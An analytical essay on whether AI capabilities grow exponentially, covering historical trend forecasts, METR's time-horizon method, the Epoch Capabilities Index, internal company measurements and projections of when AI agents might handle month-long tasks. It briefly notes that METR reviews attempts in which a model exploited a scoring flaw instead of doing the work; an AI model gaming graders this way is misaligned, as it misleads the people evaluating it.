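Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, repeated von Foerster's analysis with figures up to 2023. He finds that population began to follow a hyperbola only around 1700, on course to reach infinity in 2030, and departed from it in the twenty-first century. He attributes the hyperbolic period to fossil fuels, whereas von Foerster had credited communication. Both explanations fit the rise, so more data would not have settled the cause, but a forecaster would watch fossil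 fuel use under one and communication under the other.

Kremer's feedback loop between people and technology is the idea that carries over to AI. The loop weakened once better technology stopped leading to more births. Slate Star Codex suggests that AI could restore it by turning money directly into researchers.

### The February 2020 argument

The number of cases in an epidemic grows exponentially as long as each case causes more than one new case on average and almost everyone is still susceptible. If 100 cases keep doubling every three days, there will be about 100,000 after a month and 100 million after two, so anyone who judges the danger by the first hundred cases will badly underestimate it.

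Several writers have applied this argument to AI. In a 2025 blog post, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared people who dismiss AI because of its current mistakes to commentators who treated the Covid pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend was clear. The essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* takes a similar comparison from the philosopher William MacAskill, recalling early news reports that said it was too soon for alarm because only 300 people outside China had caught the virus. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, brought the comparison to a wide audience in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He told readers that they were living through the equivalent of February 2020, but for something much bigger than Covid.

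These writers are right that if a quantity is doubling, a low level today is poor evidence of a low level tomorrow. People also tend to forget how little growth they expected, so *Exponentially counterintuitive* recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens. But the first point only holds if the doubling continues, and there were better reasons to expect that for the virus than for AI. Epidemiologists understood how the virus spread, and nearly all of the world's almost eight billion people were susceptible, so 300 cases could double almost 25 times. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker there.

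Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. This is a good reply to Shumer, who was mostly predicting what would happen to people's jobs, but it is weaker against forecasts of capability, because a laboratory can train a better model before any company has adopted the last one.

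Epidemics and AI also grow for different reasons. A virus copies itself without anyone paying, while AI has improved because companies keep spending more on it. People slow an epidemic by avoiding one another once they notice it, but investors have so far responded to AI's improvement by putting in more money.

Even for epidemics, where the mechanism is well understood, nobody can read the end of the growth from its beginning. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, showed this with a model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. In the long run, a fraction p/(p + q) of them remain exposed. If each case would infect R₀ people without any confinement, the outbreak dies out only when

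R₀·p/(p + q) < 1

If the left side is above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. The case curve bends in both situations, so a bend does not show that the outbreak is under control.

Castro and his co-authors fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. It matched past cases well but gave only a 26% probability that the measures would bring about a peak. Cases did peak, around 18 April, possibly because the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March.

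The forecasts would have been uncertain even with accurate data. The researchers also generated error-free artificial data in which cases doubled every 1.7 days at first and about once a month under confinement. The simulated outbreak was certain to continue, yet the fit to its growing phase still left a 3% chance that it was under control, and the range of possible futures remained wide. A slowdown in an AI trend would be just as ambiguous, since it could mean either an approaching ceiling or a change to slower exponential growth.

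### Computer chips and the people who improve them

Moore's law is a well-known example of exponential growth in technology. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and chips kept roughly to that pace for decades. Plotted on a logarithmic graph, this growth looks automatic.

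It took a rapidly growing research effort to keep the line straight. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured this effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They used a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number needed to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling on schedule rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year.

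Each doubling required about 14% more researchers than the one before. If growth had been proportional to the number of researchers, as in Kremer's model, an 18-fold increase in their number would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce while research got harder by that same 14% with every doubling, a rough calculation shows that the number of components would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of 21. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight, and the curve would have flattened even with no physical limit in sight.

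Chip makers also treated Moore's law as a target, and from the 1990s they planned research around shared industry roadmaps. Even so, processor clock speeds, which had long risen along with the number of components, levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. A forecaster who had extended the trend in speed would have been wrong, even though the trend in components continued.

Chips are a closer analogy for AI than viruses are, because people produce the exponential growth in both chips and AI by spending more each year. Moore's law shows that such growth can last for decades even while each researcher achieves less. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how long the spending and the workforce can keep growing, which they can't learn from the capability curve alone.

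### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and follow logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. Without a ceiling, both would double every period. The table shows how they grow.

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 16 |
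| 6 | 39 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 99 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

Two logistic curves start at 1 and would double every period without a ceiling, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. They reach 13.9 and 16.0 after four periods, and 91 and 929 after ten. A logistic curve's growth rate is k(1 − x/K), where k is the growth rate without a ceiling, x the current size and K the ceiling. At the start, x/K is 1% for the lower ceiling and 0.01% for the higher one, so the growth rates differ by only about 1%. The ceiling has a visible effect only once the quantity has covered a good part of the distance to it.

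In practice the difference is even harder to see, because the forecaster doesn't know k either. An exponential with a doubling time of 1.05 periods passes through 1 and 13.9 and stays within about 4% of the lower logistic curve between those points. A forecaster with slightly noisy data would accept it as a good fit and predict over 700 for period ten instead of 91.

Fitting a logistic curve to the data does not solve the problem. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth was steepest on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so the fit implies that AI would never exceed twice its mid-2025 time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, already available in February 2026, had more than double the time horizon of a model released in late 2025, well after the supposed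 turning point.

The logistic fit had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that the two errors are not directly comparable. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The logistic fit minimised errors in the time horizon itself, so the few strongest models largely determined its shape. Ge and colleagues write that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and results from the next models supported this.

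Their more useful contribution is a model of how several S-curves can look like one exponential. They treat capability as a product of separate technologies, such as the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and the curves take off one after another. With k technologies whose turning points lie α years apart, the growth rate during the transition is roughly

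k − x/α

where x is the number of years since the transition began. Growth slows as one technology after another matures, and it ends with the last one unless somebody adds a new one. On this view, a forecast of continued exponential growth is a forecast of continued breakthroughs. That may be reasonable in a field that has had many, but it is a claim about researchers that no curve-fitting can confirm.

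### Breaks in both directions

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which forecasters expected a curve to flatten too early. Official forecasts repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise, but in many countries they kept falling. Von Foerster's population curve erred in the other direction by extending the rise for too long.

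The essay also gives the airspeed record as an example of a real ceiling. The record rose through several generations of engines, each with its own S-curve, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have estimated the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have seen that no government wanted to pay for the next one. Both would have needed to know what was driving the record upwards, which they could not have learned from the record alone.

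Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for a process that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will last about as long in the future as it has lasted so far. In the law's usual form, a trend that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a + t) of lasting at least t more years. If the AI trend is seven years old, this formula gives a chance of 1 − 7/9, or 22%, that it ends within the next two years.

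The rule is better than assuming that a curve will bend just when someone happens to be looking at it, but its answer depends on where the trend begins, as the population forecast shows. In 1960 the hyperbola seemed to have held for about 1,960 years, which would have made the chance of a visible break by 1993 less than 2%. If the hyperbola began only in 1700, as Yakovenko finds, the chance was 11%. The starting point is a matter of choice for AI too. Whichever date is used for population, the woman in Wolfville had better evidence than the rule could supply, because she knew why people were having children they did not want.

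## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

The length of software task that the best AI models can complete has recently been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR. In March 2025, METR put the doubling time at seven months. Epoch AI's index of general capability has also risen faster than its earlier trend. Both measures rely mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The few figures AI companies have published about their own staff's work give much shorter task lengths.

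### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest, picking out the program file from a list of four file names, takes three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

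METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of experience, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

The AI models then attempt the same tasks, using software that lets them run commands and edit files. Each model attempts every task about eight times, or six in later rounds. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, several people also review suspicious attempts, in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

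METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β·[log h − log t])

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's formula. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

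Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five, is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours then has these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
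| 4 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to compute the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are how long the tasks take people. AI agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

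### From seven months to less than four

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The table gives the doubling times in the order METR published them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

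| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent leading models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of tasks affects these numbers. For models since 2023, the old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the new set gives 131. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

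On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information for the doubling time of 3.6 months. By the same account, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

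A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. So the faster pace has continued, but there is no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

A forecast tests a trend better than a line fitted afterwards. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she gave a one in five chance of more than about 40. The November figure of a work week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of her range, though the comparison is rough because that figure comes from a different set of tasks.

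### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also tested models on tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

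Performance on these tasks has still improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar may be set below usefulness, since a model can clear it without producing a useful design. Two verbal grades can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

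Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for the difference. AI companies now improve their models partly with this method, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best when a program can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no outside tools. But that test has only about a year of data from before models learned to reason step by step, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration.

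### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. A weak model and a strong one may never have been tested on the same benchmark, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) link such models through other models and benchmarks that overlap. Their dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and excludes models with three or fewer scores.

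The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set one benchmark's difficulty to zero. Epoch AI rescales the result for its index.

The best models' capability rose by a steady 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit uses no dates, so, as with METR's line, the regularity doesn't come from the method. Ho and colleagues also compared the scores with METR's horizons and found that

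time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability and the horizon is in minutes. This relation accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. At 0.55 units a year, it makes the horizon grow 7.6-fold a year, which is a doubling time of about four months.

Recent scores are above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the trend at 14 points a year. Bogaart and her colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point, and a rate measured up to the latest record will tend to look high.

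The index and the time horizon still agree a year after Epoch AI published its rule of thumb that 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, which makes 3.8 doublings, or a 14-fold increase. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes on its first task set and 214 on its second, so GPT-6 Astra's should be 32 to 50 hours. Its reported horizon of about a work week is in that range. The two measures agree partly because both include a lot of programming. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, lists coding as one of the index's five groups of benchmarks, alongside mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

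In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) presents in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. The switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a weakness of the new version. An S-shaped curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch has to replace perfect scores with a slightly lower number. The choice of number will affect more results as models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

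A high score also doesn't guarantee good office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

### Four weaknesses of the time horizon

METR's older task set had few tasks hard enough to test the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Human times are also scarcest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The tasks in the November update are longer still, and their lengths are also estimates.

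Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons. If every task really took people twice as long as estimated, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same because the whole line on a logarithmic graph would move up without changing slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this by varying the human times in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

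An error that varies with task length does change the slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with lengths estimated by experts, they got a doubling time of only 70 days. The experts had underestimated the lengths of the easiest problems most, which lowered the weaker models' horizons and made progress look faster. METR's own tasks might have the opposite problem. If stronger programmers worked on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

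Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a person. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

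This does not explain the recent speed-up. Leading models crossed the easy stretch as their time horizon grew 17-fold in two years, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The next 12-fold increase, to Claude Opus 4.6, took only one year and was entirely in the region where difficulty climbs steadily. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

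The most serious weakness is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times METR used to measure task length lacked background knowledge, much like new employees. Kwa and colleagues tested how much that knowledge matters on a few real problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A model with an eight-hour horizon might therefore only manage jobs that take an experienced employee half an hour to an hour and a half.

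Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend extends to less orderly work, but it is limited because even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, and METR has found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

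### Measurements inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from real work contradict the famous charts. He compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with three predictions. One comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon far exceeds human abilities. He derives the other two by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. The table shows how many times longer each predicted horizon is than the horizon inside the company.

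| Prediction | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index score of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the index for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last prediction is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and 177 gives horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

The ratios in the bottom row are too high. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, several times the 40-hour work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The ratios of 33 and 41 are much better supported, because a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

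Naam's figures for OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model).

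A 46% success rate is close to 50%, so OpenAI's 50% horizon is probably around two to four hours. That is 10 to 20 times shorter than a work week, compared with a 33-fold gap at 80%. The gap at 50% is also about as large as the difference METR found between contractors and experienced staff. If OpenAI measures task length by how long its own researchers take, their knowledge of the code could explain most of this gap.

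An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), sounds more optimistic. In September the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible because an agent can complete some multi-day tasks with guidance and still fail at half of the shorter tasks when it works alone.

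Naam records three replies to his argument. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure for the comparison, but METR's own figure for GPT-6 Astra gives a gap of about the same size.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has published no comparable data, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Fable 5.2 is only 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on the index, which corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A lead of that size would explain only a factor of two in the 33-fold gap.

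The reply about impossible tasks is stronger. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot be done. Suppose 15% of requests of every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. With the β used earlier, it would do that only on tasks a twenty-fifth as long as its 50% horizon on possible tasks, whereas it would complete 80% of possible tasks at a fifth of that horizon. The measured 80% horizon would therefore be too short by a factor of five, but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

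OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Its 50% horizon is 10 to 20 times longer than its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. But a wider variety of tasks would have a similar effect, so the figures don't prove that impossible requests are the cause. Either way, Naam is right that a METR horizon of 40 hours doesn't mean a company can give an AI agent a 40-hour job and expect it to be finished.

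Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which matters more for exponential growth because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, in which METR's trend predicts only about one doubling. OpenAI's researchers also gave agents increasingly complex work over the year. If tasks of the same length became harder, the internal horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

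### Which claims of exponential growth hold up

The evidence for exponential growth is good for self-contained, automatically scored software tasks. The horizon on these tasks has risen for more than seven years, and the main uncertainties affect its level more than its slope. A single exponential no longer describes the whole period, since the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four. The change roughly coincides with the first reasoning models in late 2024. One switch to a faster exponential fits the data at least as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

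The broader claim that overall AI capability grows exponentially has no such support, because its truth depends on the scale used, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*.

Published figures show that horizons on real work are at least ten times shorter than on METR's tasks, but they don't show how fast those horizons are growing. OpenAI or Google could measure the growth by running each new model on the same set of past requests, after removing the impossible ones. If real work follows METR's trend, the horizon should grow about tenfold in a year, which would be visible even in noisy data.

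## How far ahead can the AI trend be extended?

If the time horizon of the best AI models keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will reach one working month around May 2027. At the slower average pace since 2019, it would reach that length in July 2028. If the standard is reliable work inside a company rather than success on half of METR's tasks, the same extrapolation gives dates as late as 2032.

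### From five hours to a working month

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes on its enlarged task set. A working month is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long. Five doublings multiply a quantity by 32, so the horizon has to double almost exactly five times. In general,

time needed = D × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

where D is the doubling time and log₂ gives the number of doublings.

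Meeting a stricter standard takes more doublings. The 80% horizon on METR's tasks is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a fivefold gap adds 2.3 doublings. For work inside a company, the table uses the gaps from the previous section. At 50% success the gap is at least tenfold, which adds 3.3 doublings. At 80% success Naam finds a 33-fold gap at OpenAI, which adds five doublings.

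| Standard for a 167-hour horizon | Doublings | Every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 5.0 | July 2028 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 7.3 | October 2029 | July 2028 | February 2028 |
| Company work, 50% success | 8.3 | May 2030 | November 2028 | May 2028 |
| Company work, 80% success | 12.3 | July 2032 | April 2030 | August 2029 |

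The choice of standard moves the date by two to four years, more than the choice of doubling time does. The factor of five is also uncertain. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5's two horizons as 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.5 were 289 and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. A ratio that high would add another doubling to the second row.

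The last two rows assume that horizons on company work grow as fast as horizons on METR's tasks, which nobody has shown. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes in autumn 2026. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in September 2029, close to the table's date. If it doubles half as often, it will take until August 2032.

Measurement error affects the dates less. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Using the low end moves the September 2027 date four months later, and using the high end moves it five months earlier. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, which brings every date forward by about half a doubling time.

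Models released over the past year have already narrowed the range of dates. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI had tested by early October 2026, has a horizon of about 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times would have given 16, 29 and 40 hours by then. The third matches the measured horizon, but this isn't an independent check, because Faisal's 3.6-month doubling time comes from the same update as the 40-hour figure. Reaching the horizon in the first row now takes only two more doublings, so its three dates become November, July and May 2027, and the spread between them shrinks from fourteen months to six.

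### What has to keep growing

The best data are on computing capacity. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The time horizon grew faster just as growth in new capacity slowed, so it does not simply follow the supply of chips.

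The clearest limit on this growth is money. If each year's chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar than the last, spending must grow 1.8-fold a year for annual additions of computing power to grow 2.5-fold. If AI hardware and data centres now take 0.5% of gross world product, or about $600 billion, they would take 5% after four years and nearly all of it after nine. The present growth rate therefore cannot last far into the 2030s, and sustaining it even until 2030 would take some $6 trillion a year by then. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Their combined revenue would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year for four years to match that spending. Investors can pay in advance of revenue, but only while they expect it to arrive.

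Electricity could become scarce at about the same time. If chips also do 40% more computation per watt each year, the power that each year's new chips need grows tenfold in four years. Annual additions that draw 10 gigawatts today would then draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. The US grid would have to supply most of this, because 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 went to the United States. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a forecaster can judge the supply for 2028 from projects already under way, but not for 2031.

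Chip factories also take years to build, so chip supply is fairly predictable in the near term. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the leading models. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Chip supply is therefore unlikely to limit how widely people can use AI agents before 2028, though it could still limit the training of better models.

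The limit on training data depends on the kind of task. If a program can mark the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming, a company can generate new data by letting its models practise for as long as it can invent harder tasks and pay for the attempts. Tasks that a person has to judge become slower and more expensive to mark as they get longer. There is no good estimate of when either supply of data will run short.

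Algorithmic gains have no known ceiling either. David Roodman and Luke Emberson find that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. By their measure, AI gets cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms, and reaching an old level of performance more cheaply is easier than reaching a new one. The history of computer chips also shows that steady gains can require a rapidly growing number of researchers.

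The inputs to AI development give no strong reason to expect the trend to stop in the next two years. By about 2030, continuing it will require either enormous spending or much larger gains from better algorithms.

### Did reinforcement learning give a one-time boost?

In early 2026 some forecasters argued that the fast trend would end sooner, in 2026 or 2027. Until 2024, AI companies used only a small part of their training computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part very quickly without using much more computation in total. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, is a fifty-fold increase, but a company can do that only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training computation, and the doubling time of the horizon should return to about seven months.

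On this view, the gains already made would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, the horizon is about ten times longer than it would have been after two years of doubling every seven months.

The computation needed for training supports the argument. A model learns from whole attempts, and longer tasks need longer attempts. If the computation per attempt rises in proportion to task length, it grows tenfold a year at the current pace, while new computing capacity grows only 2.5-fold. Companies can avoid some of this computation by training on shorter tasks, if the skills carry over to long ones.

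The slowdown had not begun by November 2026, when METR's update still gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

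Other measures show a smaller change. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 1.4 times as fast as the earlier trend. The time horizon has grown no faster than the 89-day doubling that METR found for models since 2024. The forecasters were wrong about 2026, but they may still be right that the boost from reinforcement learning is fading, since help from AI in research could have replaced it.

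The end of 2027 will be a better test. Starting from 40 hours in October 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 180 hours by then, and a 3.6-month one gives about 720.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of the time horizon have been too high and others too low. The table compares several with the actual results. The first is a calculation that extends METR's original trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour in February 2025.

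| Forecast | For | Predicted horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend of March 2025, extended | October 2026 | 7 hours | about 40 hours |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario | August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| *AI 2027*, at 80% success | end of 2025 | 4 hours | about half an hour |
| Cotra, January 2026 | end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | about 40 hours by autumn |
| Cotra, March 2026 | end of 2026 | over 100 hours | still open |

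METR's original trend was based on six years of data, but after nineteen months its projection was too low by a factor of more than five. It would not have reached 40 hours until March 2028. The long record was misleading because progress had already sped up in 2024, too recently to affect the average much.

The fast scenario comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress from scaling up reinforcement learning. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress did speed up, but less than he had expected.

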